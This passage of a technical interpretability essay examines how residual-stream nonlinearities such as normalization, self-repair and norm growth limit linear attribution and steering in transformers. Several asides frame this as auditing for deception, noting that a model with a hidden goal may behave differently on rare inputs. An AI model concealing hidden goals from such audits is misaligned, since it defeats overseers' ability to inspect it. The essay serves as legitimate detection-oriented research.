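where $R(\alpha)$ collects the writes of the later blocks. Those blocks read a normalized stream, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ outweighs everything else and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$, which does not depend on the prompt at all. The final stream is then almost exactly the added vector, as a naive linear account would have it, but the model has stopped responding to its input.

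In experiments on eleven models, with strengths up to 200, the probabilities of most tokens related to the steered concept rose, peaked and fell again, which is consistent with this picture. That curve alone is not evidence against linearity, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived it from a simplified model whose logits are exactly linear in $\alpha$. The softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so the others fall as a few tokens end up with almost all the probability. The concept as a whole only becomes more likely in the simplified model, and real models mostly followed that pattern too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which used coefficients from 1 to 20, found instead that the target trait became more pronounced at first and then faded, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout.

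Averages can also hide irregular effects on individual inputs. A common score for steering is the slope of a line fitted to the average logit differences at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also counts the inputs on which steering pushes the model the wrong way, which the slope does not show.

Later blocks can also undo a change. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the part of an injected vector along its original direction shrank exponentially over the following layers. This measure is absolute, so growth in the rest of the stream cannot explain the decline, and later blocks must have written against the vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar repair in ten models after a small component of the stream was rotated by about 100 degrees.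 In *GEMS* (2026), repeated additions over a range of layers raised the stream's norm to 3.4 times its normal value at layer 18, but by layer 28 it had dropped to 1.57 times normal. These results count against the claim that a signal written to the stream remains available to every later layer.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

Even if a model did respond linearly, an auditor could still split its stream into the wrong parts. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the stream, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. They argue that methods like SAEs, which decompose one layer's activations in isolation, tend to find features of the activations.

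One of their examples is a model that takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as independent. In the data, the pairs always fall on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find this curve and may think it is important, even though the model doesn't use it.

In another example, a model's inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will still learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active per input instead of two. The sparsity penalty, which is meant to make SAE features simple, therefore produces features that don't match the variables the model uses.

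A third example is a block that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. Only one direction in the space of the ten neurons matters to the rest of the model, and it can't be identified from the activations alone. In a realistic block that computes thousands of such functions at once, the unused directions could look meaningful because they would be active on related inputs.

Two papers offer some further evidence for this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that standard automated scores for SAE features cannot be used to distinguish a trained model from a random one. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score can come from patterns in the text. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial streams from SAE features and found that they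 lacked the plateaus around real streams.

Readers of the post objected that researchers can rule out the unused curve by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that this test gives some signal but cannot distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. Other readers thought that "red square" is a useful feature for a human even if the model represents colour and shape separately. The reply was that the raw neurons also contain all the information, and that a decomposition is meant to find the parts the model uses. If researchers need to examine the later computation to find those parts, the activations alone are not enough.

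The readers' point has some force for an audit. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents deception may not need to know the model's exact internal variables. But the auditor does need to know that a "deception" feature reflects something the model acts on, not just the presence of deceptive people in the text. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their argument is not conclusive. The raised exponents for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B show that the model treats at least some of these directions differently from random ones. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that an exponent above 2 does not prove that a direction is a feature.

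One remedy is to use information about later layers when choosing the features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) does this with the average Jacobian from the J-lens. It projects the stream onto the few directions that account for most of the effect on the final stream, then trains the SAE. This should remove patterns with no average effect on the output, but it would not by itself separate colour from shape.

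### A middle position

A middle view, between the shared linear channel and Hewitt's scepticism, is that the stream is approximately linear once researchers have measured and corrected the known distortions. Barez and colleagues already call the additive channel an approximation. On the middle view, researchers have to measure the size of the error for the particular model, layer and kind of change.

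*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits linear maps that predict a later stream from an earlier one and tests them feature by feature. When a map predicts a feature well, the model has carried that feature forward linearly; otherwise, later blocks have probably recomputed it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a linear readout recovers a concept and used this to predict whether steering would work. Among linearly readable concepts, the rank correlation between readout accuracy and steering success was 0.86 in a Qwen model and 0.84 in a Llama model, though with only 13 and 14 groups of concepts. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the linear readout recovered none of five kinds of facts, while a small nonlinear probe recovered all five.

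Linear approximations can also help researchers catch mistakes. Researchers sometimes copy part of the stream from a run on one input into a run on another. Training can find a single direction whose transfer changes the output more than copying the entire stream does, and this can be mistaken for proof that the direction carries the concept. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In one of their examples, copying a learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as copying the whole stream did, so the rest of the stream must have moved it back by about twice the whole stream's effect. They traced most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards large effects.

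The middle position fits the experiments best, but its corrections usually come from averages over ordinary text. A model with a hidden goal may behave differently on rare inputs. Also, a linear map fitted on one plateau will not predict a jump to another.

The three views differ on how much five properties of real models matter. Defenders of the shared channel expect each property to cause only minor errors. Hewitt's argument gives no reason to expect that, and the middle position allows for large errors that are regular enough to correct. Analysts need to know whether the normalization factor is steady enough to treat as a constant, whether the stream grows so much with depth that early writes become negligible, and whether massive activations distort the measurements. They also need to know whether single coordinates behave differently from other directions, and whether a direction found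 at one layer means the same thing at the next.

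## How normalization changes what each component contributes

Normalization divides every write to the residual stream by a number that depends on all the other writes. When analysts credit a component with part of the output, most take this number from the run they are studying and treat it as a constant. This introduces no error in a description of that run, but it can cause large errors when they predict what the model would do without the component.

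### The derivative of RMSNorm

Without its gain, RMSNorm maps the stream $x$ to $\sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. Suppose the stream changes by a small vector $\delta$, and let $\hat{x} = x/\lVert x\rVert$ be the stream's direction. To first order, the norm changes only by the part of $\delta$ that lies along the stream:

$$\lVert x+\delta\rVert \approx \lVert x\rVert + \hat{x}\cdot\delta .$$

Dividing $x + \delta$ by this and dropping terms of second order gives

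$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x+\delta\rVert} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\hat{x} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\big(\delta - (\hat{x}\cdot\delta)\,\hat{x}\big),$$

so the Jacobian is

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\big(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\big).$$

A gain $g$ multiplies each row by the matching entry of $g$. Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}/\lVert x\rVert$, the same write has less effect on a longer stream, which matters because streams usually grow with depth. The bracket removes the part of the change that is parallel to the stream, so a write that points exactly along the stream makes it longer without changing the next block's input.

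Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove the second property for any step whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input. If $\mathrm{norm}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{norm}(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, differentiating both sides at $\alpha = 1$ gives $Jx = 0$. (This is very slightly inexact in real implementations, which add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The property also means that a model with a final normalization cannot lower its loss just by lengthening the last stream. Without one, a longer stream makes the model more confident and lowers the loss once the correct token has the highest logit, so training pushes the norm up.

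In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed exact Jacobians for the parts of a trained model. Attention and feed-forward blocks expanded small disturbances, while normalization and the residual connections counteracted the expansion. The formula for $J$ is consistent with this effect of normalization, since $J$ discards part of every change and shrinks the rest whenever the stream's root mean square is above one.

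### Folding away everything except the division

LayerNorm looks more complicated, because it also subtracts the mean and adds a bias. These extra steps are all linear, though, and an analyst can merge them into neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean multiplies the stream by the matrix

$$P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. The standard deviation is $\lVert Px\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. If the next operation has the matrix $W$ and the bias $c$, its result is

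$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\,Px}{\lVert Px\rVert} + (Wb + c).$$

The analyst can therefore remove the gain and bias by storing $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ in place of $W$ and $Wb + c$ in place of $c$. To remove $P$, the analyst applies it to the embeddings and to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. The stream then always has a mean of zero. The model's output stays the same because every block already subtracted the mean.

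After these changes, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both only divide by the norm. For example, subtracting the mean from the stream (1, 2, 3, 6) gives (−2, −1, 0, 3), and RMSNorm of that vector equals LayerNorm of the original. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has a function that does the folding. No fixed matrix can reproduce the division, because the divisor changes with the input.

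### Two writes

Suppose two components write $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$ to an otherwise empty stream. Their sum (3, 4) has norm 5, so the next reader receives (0.6, 0.8), leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$. If a researcher removes $a$, the stream becomes (0, 4), with norm 4, and the reader receives (0, 1). The contribution of $b$ has risen from 0.8 to 1, although its component wrote the same vector both times. An analysis that froze the scale at 5 would have predicted 0.8.

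Now suppose the reader is the output matrix, and the logit of some token is the sum of the two coordinates, 1.4. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.6 of it to $a$ and 0.8 to $b$. But removing either one alone lowers the logit to 1.0, a drop of 0.4, so the two writes look equally important under ablation even though attribution ranks $b$ higher. The attributions add up to the full logit, while the ablation effects add up to only 0.8.

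The mismatch is worse for small changes. If $a$ shrinks by 10%, the logit falls by about 0.012, but a frozen scale predicts a fall of 0.06. The stream (3, 4) points in almost the same direction as (1, 1), the direction this logit measures, so increasing $a$ raises the logit but also lengthens the stream, and dividing by that length cancels most of the increase.

Neither method has made a mistake here. Attribution splits up one run, and ablation compares two runs with different scales.

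A frozen-scale calculation gives the correct token ranking after a write is removed, provided the final normalization is an RMSNorm and no later block reacts to the removal. Recomputing the scale then multiplies all logits by the same factor, so the calculation is wrong only about the gaps between logits, and therefore about the model's confidence. With LayerNorm, the folded bias adds a token-specific constant to each logit that does not rescale, so a close ranking could change. This holds only for the final normalization, because blocks in the middle of the model process their rescaled input nonlinearly.

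### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component with a large attribution, the output often changes less than they expect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described an early case in *The Hydra Effect*, where they ablated single attention layers of a language model and another layer compensated for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In the two-write example, however, the loss is partly made up without any component responding to the missing write.

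Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tried to tell these causes apart. They ablated single attention heads on up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of text, by replacing each head's output with what it had produced on unrelated text. They then compared two changes: the change in the logit of the correct next token, and the change in the head's own direct contribution to that logit (DE, for direct effect):

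$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, where the model did better without the head.

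In the simplest case, where no later component reacts, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation. Removing $a$ in the two-write example gives 0.25 · 1.4 − 1.25 · 0.6 = −0.4, as it should.

The first term multiplies the entire logit, so a small change in scale can hide most of a head's effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

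In practice the scale usually shrinks. Rushing and Nanda attribute this to heads tending to write in a direction the stream already points. Removing a head's output then shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. They checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they substituted output from other text, on 99% when they substituted the head's average output, and on all of them when they substituted zeros. For another head in the model's last layer, only normalization could compensate, because the model runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel and no block comes after the head. Replacing that head's output with zeros could even raise the correct token's logit where the head had been helping.

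Rushing and Nanda put the role of normalization at around 30%. They measure this as a share of the head's original direct effect, but in their discussion they describe it as an upper estimate of normalization's share of self-repair. The two shares can differ widely. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's effect, then 30% of the effect is half of the repair. They also capped the ratio for each token between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they treat the result more as a sign that the effect exists than as a measurement of its size. Part of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward block that had been partly cancelling the head's write and cancelled less of it after the ablation.

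A later study, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), held the normalization fixed and measured how much self-repair remained. It used a mechanism that researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name. The logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Removing the three heads reduces this margin to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. With the three heads removed and the backups held at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

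Their method scores each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows when the three main heads are removed. A true backup outscored a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time. They then repeated the test with every normalization scale held at its value from the undisturbed run. The backups' ablation effects still grew about 80% as much as before, and the 94.1% figure rose to 98.3% because fixing the scales removed the rescaling that had also raised many unrelated heads' scores.

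The 80% and the earlier 30% measure different things, and Gong and colleagues obtained the 80% from one mechanism in a small model. Still, their result shows that self-repair is not merely a side effect of normalization, because most of the self-repair in this mechanism comes from components that behave differently after the ablation.

### Models without LayerNorm

If normalization complicates attribution this much, researchers might prefer to study a model without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made one from GPT-2 small by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, $\bar\sigma$, averaged over sample text:

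$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + b .$$

Making this replacement everywhere at once left the model's loss above 20 or undefined, and training could not repair it. Heimersheim therefore replaced one normalization at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. First tokens and end-of-text tokens temporarily needed their own constant, because their residual stream vectors are much longer than those of other tokens. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

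On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the best resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same training but kept its LayerNorm. On The Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. This difference of 0.05 means that the model without LayerNorm gives the correct token about 5% less probability on a typical prediction. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would raise the loss by the same amount.

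In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 and added a training penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions. Kanavalau and colleagues later removed the normalizations together by fading them out during training, and also tried keeping only the final one. The table gives the increase in loss over control models that had extra training but kept LayerNorm. The "one at a time" columns are from Baroni and colleagues, and the "faded out" columns are from Kanavalau and colleagues.

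| GPT-2 size | One at a time, OpenWebText | One at a time, filtered Pile | Faded out except the final one, OpenWebText | All faded out, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.063 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Large | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.035 | +0.051 |

Removing normalization raises the loss slightly at every model size. The increase does not clearly grow with size, though the largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.5 billion parameters. More training did not close the gap in Baroni and colleagues' models. On the unfiltered Pile, their XL model had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was about 1.1, close to the original's. A very small number of sequences raised the average, apparently because the model's predictions on them were extremely overconfident. The filtered Pile leaves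 out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. Such a model is a risky stand-in for the original in an audit, since the two can behave similarly on almost all text and differ enormously on rare inputs.

Baroni and colleagues then tested whether the new models were easier to interpret. They first compared each head's direct logit attribution with its exact direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control model, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The comparison involves no later blocks, so the error comes entirely from freezing the final scale.

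Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying an activation from one run into another. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output, which avoids running the model separately for every component. On 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, the method's errors were about as large without LayerNorm, so the other nonlinear parts of the model must cause most of them. Many had suspected that LayerNorm was the main cause, because the gradient vanishes for changes parallel to the residual stream.

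The models without LayerNorm also lost a mechanism for lowering their confidence. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block, which have large output weights but shift all logits by nearly the same amount. By itself, this shift has almost no effect on the probabilities. But the neurons also lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final normalization shrinks all the other contributions and the model becomes less certain. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm, which was overconfident in general. An analyst who looked only at which tokens these neurons favour would have concluded that they do almost nothing.

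Heimersheim took the small loss in performance as evidence that researchers who treat LayerNorm as linear are probably not missing important behaviour. That is reasonable for language modelling as a whole. But the models' weights had to change to compensate for the replacement, and the confidence neurons show that the original GPT-2 uses LayerNorm's division to regulate its confidence.

### Frozen scales in attribution graphs

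An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to its output. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, the nodes are active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits, and the edges are linear effects of one node on another. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what the feed-forward blocks compute. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes transcoders in which one feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. The approximation is imperfect, so researchers add the remaining error back in to make the feed-forward outputs match the real model's on that prompt.

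Two obstacles to linearity remain, the attention weights and the normalization. Researchers fix both at the values they had on the prompt. Take a source feature with activation $z_s$ that writes along the direction $d_s$, and a later feature at the same position that reads along $e_t$. Leaving attention aside, and with RMSNorm, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = \frac{z_s}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\; e_t \cdot (g \odot d_s),$$

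where $x$ is the stream that the later feature reads. On this prompt $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is simply a number. The edges into a feature, together with the error terms and biases, therefore add up exactly to its input. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, use the same step to split a model's logits into one term per block, and for any single run their split is exact too.

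A graph uses the normalization value from the run itself, so it leaves that run unchanged. Heimersheim made a much more drastic change to GPT-2 by using one constant for all text. GPT-2's failure with that constant is therefore not evidence against the graphs.

A graph can mispredict the effect of an intervention. Switching off a feature changes the length of the stream at every later normalization, so all the edges after it need a new divisor. The attention weights may also shift, and features that were inactive on the original prompt, and so are missing from the graph, may become active. Gong and colleagues proved that this last change can be impossible to predict from the undisturbed run. They constructed a model in which two components have the same activation and gradient and no ablation effect, yet only one of them takes over when a third component fails. In GPT-2 small, the best of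 the standard attribution scores they computed from the undisturbed model ranked a true backup above another head only 66.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for their own method. A score based on which heads are active together reached 93% without removing the three main heads, but ablating the heads it picked matched the effect of ablating the true backups much less closely than ablating the heads their own method picked.

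A single feature's attribution can be hard to interpret even without an intervention. Goodfire studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the end year must be later than the start year. One influential feature was most active on the later years in texts full of dates, which fits the task. Yet its direct contribution favoured large numbers regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year ended in 90. Goodfire tentatively suggests that the attribution measures the feature in isolation, while its activations reflect the whole context.

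### How small the distortion is

The best argument for treating the scale as a constant is that it barely varies. Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, an independent preprint, reports that the standard deviation of the stream's norm across prompts was between 2.3% and 3.6% of the mean in seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Heimersheim relied on earlier observations that the scale is fairly stable except at first tokens and end-of-text tokens.

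A norm that varies so little can still lead to errors of 49% because the same distortion can be a much larger share of one head's effect than of the whole logit. A 3% change in the scale changes a logit of 15 by 0.45, which is almost as much as a head with a direct effect of 0.5 contributes. The distortion matters less for a whole layer, or for a group of heads that together contribute several logits. Guda's figures also describe undisturbed runs on different prompts, and an ablation can change the norm more than a different prompt does, particularly if the researcher substitutes zeros.

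Near-orthogonality to the all-ones vector is weaker evidence for a linear workspace. If a stream is almost perpendicular to that vector, the mean of its entries is close to zero, so LayerNorm does nearly the same thing as RMSNorm. This makes it easier to compare models that use different normalizations. But subtracting the mean is linear and can be folded into the weights whatever the angle, and both normalizations still divide by the norm, which is nonlinear.

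### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an auditor finds that one head contributes 0.5 to the logit of a deceptive answer. The auditor can conclude that the head's output directly favours that answer on this prompt, and can compare its contribution with those of other heads in the same run. If the final normalization is an RMSNorm, the auditor can also work out which token would have had the highest logit without the head's output, assuming the outputs of later blocks would not have changed.

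The auditor cannot conclude that disabling the head would lower the logit by 0.5 or stop the model from giving the answer. An ablation with little effect does not show that the head was unimportant, since rescaling or a backup may have compensated for its loss. A component with near-zero attribution may also matter. It may act through the scale, as the confidence neurons do, supply information to later blocks, or be a backup that has not yet been needed.

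The auditor can remove some of this uncertainty with little computation. Subtracting the head's write from the final stream and normalizing again gives the exact direct effect. The auditor can then ablate the head twice, first with all normalization scales fixed at their original values, then with the scales free to change. The difference between the two results is due to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda advise against ablating with zeros, because zeros disturb the norm most. If the deceptive answer survives both ablations, the auditor should look for components whose effect grew when the head was removed, and ablate those together with the head.

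## Growth of the stream with depth, and designs that limit it

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, often by several times, so the same write has less effect later in the model. A write that made up a sizeable part of the stream early on also becomes a small part of it later, even if no block has cancelled any of it.

### How fast the stream grows

Interpretability researchers described this growth in 2023, in most detail for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer. The first token, which has an exceptional norm, does not follow this pattern. Many other models also had long stretches of exponential growth. In very small models the growth rate rose with depth, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm fell near the final layer.

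At 4.5% per layer, the stream's norm grows by a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ over 48 layers. Suppose an early block writes a vector with 5% of the stream's norm, and no later block changes it. By the last layer, that vector has only about 0.6% of the norm (5% / 8.3).

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth in three models while fitting a mathematical description of how the stream changes from layer to layer:

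| Model | Layers | Growth over the analysed range | Growth factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 4.3 times | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.5 times | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4.4 times | 1.326 |

The samples come from a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, and a constant growth rate doesn't fit over that range. In Qwen, 18 layers at 1.326 per layer would lengthen the stream about 160 times, not 4.4 times. In GPT-2 small, six layers at 1.111 per layer would give a factor of only 1.9. Either the growth is very uneven, or the two columns average over tokens and layers in different ways. A rate measured in one part of a model is therefore a poor guide to the rest. The factor of 8.3 for GPT-2 XL is also a slight extrapolation, since the 36 layers with steady growth account for a factor of 4.9.

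### What exponential growth requires

Suppose the next write has $r$ times the stream's norm and makes an angle $\theta$ with the stream. The new norm is

$$\lVert x + w \rVert = \lVert x \rVert \sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2}.$$

If the writes are independent and equally long, they are roughly perpendicular to the stream, so their squared lengths add up and the stream's norm after $n$ writes is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The norm would then grow by about 5% between layers 10 and 11 but by only 1.2% between layers 40 and 41. On a logarithmic scale, this curve would flatten with depth, but GPT-2 XL's curve does not.

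If $n$ equally long writes all point in the same direction as the stream, their lengths add up and the norm grows in proportion to $n$. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the growth of the stream in pre-norm models this way. The percentage growth per layer still falls with depth.

For exponential growth, the writes have to get longer in proportion to the stream, so that $r$ stays the same and every layer multiplies the norm by the same factor. The required length depends on alignment. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a write pointing along it needs a norm equal to 4.5% of the stream's, while a perpendicular write needs about 30%. GPT-2 XL's writes lie between these extremes, since they would produce far less growth than observed if they were uncorrelated with the stream and far more if they were perfectly aligned with it.

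Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, encountered this compounding when they built a network that multiplies every write by the stream's current norm. Early in training, a block's output points largely in the direction of its input. Each block therefore multiplied the norm by a factor greater than one, so the norm grew exponentially with depth. Gradients in late layers could be many orders of magnitude larger than in early layers.

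An ordinary pre-norm block has no such multiplier, and normalization removes the stream's length from its input. Its writes can keep pace only if later blocks have learned to write more, or if some other property of later streams, such as a larger number of active features, makes them write more. Measurements on GPT-2 XL support the first explanation. The combined value and output matrices of the attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs. When researchers fed random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward blocks, the outputs also grew across layers 30 to 43 at the rate seen in real text.

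This evidence is less clear for the feed-forward blocks, where none of the weight matrices grows at the expected rate. Instead, the fraction of neurons that a random input activates rises from roughly layer 5 to layer 20. Random inputs are an imperfect substitute for real streams, though, because they activate about four times as many neurons.

### Explanations for the growth

One explanation is that a model can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it. To cancel an earlier write $v$, a block has to write exactly $-v$. But the block reads a normalized stream, so its input is the same whether $v$ has length 10 in a stream of length 100 or length 20 in a stream of length 200. Making every new write 4.5% longer shrinks old content relative to the stream and doesn't depend on the length of $v$.

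This is plausible, but Guda's figures from seven larger models weaken it. The norm in those models varied by only about 3% between prompts, so a block that had learned the typical norm could cancel most of an old write, with an error of a few percent. The falling norms at the end of some EleutherAI models also show that blocks can write in the direction opposite to the stream when training favours it.

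Figliolia and Millidge attribute the growth mainly to addition. Even a write perpendicular to the stream lengthens it, so the norm rises unless writes systematically point against the stream's current direction. They consider this harmful because later blocks must write longer vectors to have the same influence. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such long writes, and a block without access to the norm can scale its writes to match it only on average across tokens. They connect the problem to the finding that researchers can often remove deep layers with little loss of performance.

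Growth can dilute writes to the stream in two ways, which a measurement of total growth cannot distinguish. With exponential growth at constant $r$, late writes grow in proportion to the stream, while early writes become a smaller and smaller share of it. With square-root growth, every write has the same share of the final stream, but a late write changes the stream less when it is added than an early write did.

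Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, argue that growth is useful. In 16 models from nine families, they found that the learned gains of the normalization steps get larger and change direction gradually with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow a common upward path. They interpret this as a code for the layer's position in the model, like the codes models use for a token's position in the text. But a gain that changes smoothly with depth need not serve as a code. It may be how training makes later blocks respond more strongly.

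### Whether early content is lost

Researchers measure a model's effective layer horizon by letting each block read only the writes from the most recent $k$ layers. The horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model still behaves much as before. If the horizon were short, an analyst tracing a mechanism could ignore direct connections between distant layers.

In GPT-2 XL, the loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizons, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. It fell smoothly as $k$ increased, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon. The GPT-2 XL result suggests that the importance of old writes decays gradually, but it exaggerates the decay. A horizon of 25 layers does not affect the first 25 layers of a 48-layer model, because there are no older writes to hide from them. Part of the improvement at large $k$ therefore comes from the horizon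 affecting fewer layers. Enforcing every horizon only from layer 20 onwards would remove this bias for horizons of up to 20.

Growth alone would not produce a sharp cutoff either. If the stream grows 4.5% per layer, a write's share of it falls to 64% of its original value after 10 layers and 33% after 25. This fits the high loss at a horizon of 10, where the experiment hides writes that still make up a substantial part of the stream.

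A later block can still recover a component that makes up a small share of the stream by multiplying it by larger weights, provided other writes don't obscure it. Whether they do depends on their directions. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 coordinates, so a stream of norm 100 that is spread evenly over them has a typical component of 100/√1,600 = 2.5 along any one direction. An early write of length 5 stands out against that. Once the stream has grown to 830, the typical component is about 21, and the same write is hard to detect. But if later blocks leave its direction free, as Elhage and colleagues' picture of separate subspaces suggests, the write remains as easy to read as it was at first.

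The Kimi Team take the more pessimistic view that summation buries early information and that later layers cannot selectively recover it. This is true of writes that share a direction, because nobody can recover two numbers from their sum alone, but it needn't be true of writes in separate subspaces. A model can also preserve old content by copying it into a new write with a larger norm. An auditor can test for a particular piece of information by training probes at several depths, which is more informative than measuring that information's share of the norm.

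### The same function with different norms

Raw norms have a more basic limitation. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their streams have different lengths at every depth. Choose any positive number $a_l$ for each depth and define a new stream $\tilde{x}_l = a_l x_l$. Its update rule is

$$\tilde{x}_{l+1} = \frac{a_{l+1}}{a_l}\Big[\tilde{x}_l + a_l F_l(\mathrm{norm}(\tilde{x}_l))\Big].$$

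Normalization removes the factor $a_l$, so every block receives the same input as before. The bracket is then $a_l(x_l + F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l)))$, or $a_l x_{l+1}$, and the factor in front turns it into $a_{l+1}x_{l+1}$. The final normalization removes the last factor, which leaves the logits unchanged. But the Jacobian from layer $l$ to the final stream does change:

$$\tilde{J}_l = \frac{a_N}{a_l} J_l .$$

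Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onward. The logits changed by at most 0.000014, while the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled. The check needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in bfloat16 caused a drift of about 3%.

A measurement that differs between two networks with identical behaviour cannot by itself show what matters for that behaviour. Comparing raw norms or the overall size of Jacobians between layers is therefore not a valid measure of importance. The Jacobian argument requires scaling constants that differ between layers, because with a single constant for the whole model, $a_N/a_l$ would be one everywhere.

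Mazaheri cautions that the rescaled network needs a multiplier on the residual connection, which a plain pre-norm transformer lacks. The rescaled network is therefore a different architecture that computes the same function, not the same model with different weights. Someone comparing layers within one plain model can reply that a write's length does have a definite meaning, because the multipliers are fixed at one and the write enters the final sum at that length. But this length describes the direct path to the output, and we can infer little from it about the write's effect on other blocks.

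The argument doesn't apply to shares at a single depth, because rescaling multiplies a write and the rest of the stream by the same number. The fall from 5% to 0.6% in GPT-2 XL is therefore a real property of the computation, even though the factor of 8.3 could differ in an equivalent network.

### Designs that keep a single stream

Several designs limit growth without giving up the single running vector. Layer-norm scaling reduces what each block reads. In layer $\ell$, counting from zero, the update is

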